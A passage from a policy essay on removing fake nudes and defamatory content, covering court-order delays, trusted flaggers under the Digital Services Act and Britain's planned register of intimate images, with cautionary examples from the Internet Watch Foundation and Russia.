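A court-first rule is a bad one for fake nudes and child abuse imagery because the delay harms victims. Suppose a fake nude gets 1,000 views an hour. If the platform removes it within 48 hours, it will have had up to 48,000 views. If the woman needs a court order and gets one in three weeks, it will have had 504,000. Most posts get their views early, so the order may arrive after nearly all the harm has happened. She may also have to pay a lawyer, ask permission to sue anonymously, and show the image to strangers.

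With defamation, delay also harms the person accused, but removing a true accusation can harm many other people. A sensible compromise is for the developer to block an accusation only under a court order, but to add a correction on good evidence.

### Trusted flaggers

Platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from trusted flaggers, but they still decide whether to act on them. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can give trusted flagger status to an organisation that has relevant expertise, is independent of the platforms, and reports carefully and accurately. The flagger must publish an annual report, and the regulator can withdraw its status if too many of its reports are wrong.

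A specialist flagger may recognise a banned slogan or a terrorist group's new logo that an ordinary moderator would miss, but companies may stop checking the reports they receive. If a flagger is right 95% of the time and sends 10,000 reports, automatic removal would take down 500 lawful items. When Germany appointed a reporting centre called REspect! as its first trusted flagger in 2024, critics accused the government of outsourcing censorship. That charge is too strong because REspect! can only report content, but it would be fairer if platforms removed everything it reported.

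Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister appoint trusted flaggers for intimate images. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that these flaggers could help companies decide whether an image is covered. A charity that works with victims would judge this better than a moderator, because it could talk to the woman shown, but it couldn't find images in private chats. Flaggers may be more useful to AI developers before release, when they can supply code words and difficult cases for testing.

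### Official lists

The same British Act requires platforms and search services to deal with a reported intimate image within 48 hours, but it leaves a good deal of judgment to the company. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the duty does not apply if the provider considers that the content isn't an unlawfully shared intimate image, or that whoever reported it is neither the person shown nor someone acting for them.

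A planned register would remove more of that judgment. Osborne Clarke reports that ministers can set up an official register of intimate images and require services to remove the listed images and stop users from encountering them. Ministers can also charge fees and introduce penalties of up to £3 million. A woman would then need to prove her case only once, not to every website. Services could recognise copies by their digital fingerprints without sharing the picture itself.

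For an AI developer, the register would help only with pictures it already contained. The developer could refuse to edit a listed nude photograph, but the clothed photographs that people gave Grok would not be on the register, and each new edit would have a new fingerprint. A list would not work for threats or defamation, because whether words are unlawful can depend on their context, such as whether they are being quoted.

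Lists also spread mistakes. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that lists child abuse material for internet companies, added to its list a Wikipedia page showing the cover of a 1976 rock album with a naked girl on it. Most large British internet providers blocked the page, which inadvertently stopped many people from editing Wikipedia. The charity reversed its decision within days, after a public argument. That argument was possible only because Wikipedia's readers noticed the block, and few people would notice if a list stopped a chatbot from answering.

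Governments can also extend a list to speech they dislike. Russia started a register of banned websites in 2012, initially for child abuse material, drugs and suicide. Internet providers could already block whatever the state named when a law passed the next year let prosecutors have calls to unauthorised protests blocked without going to court. In March 2014 the authorities used that law to block opposition news sites.

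Britain's register would cover a much narrower subject, and a democratic parliament has approved it, but ministers will decide much of how it works. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records that in March Baroness Kidron objected in the House of Lords to giving "one person in one department" such wide power to regulate AI services. The same concern applies to an official list. Parliament could limit the risk by confining the register to intimate images in the statute itself, giving it to a body that ministers can't direct, and letting anyone whose picture it blocks appeal to a judge. An outside auditor would also need to inspect random entries, since the public can't be allowed to see them.
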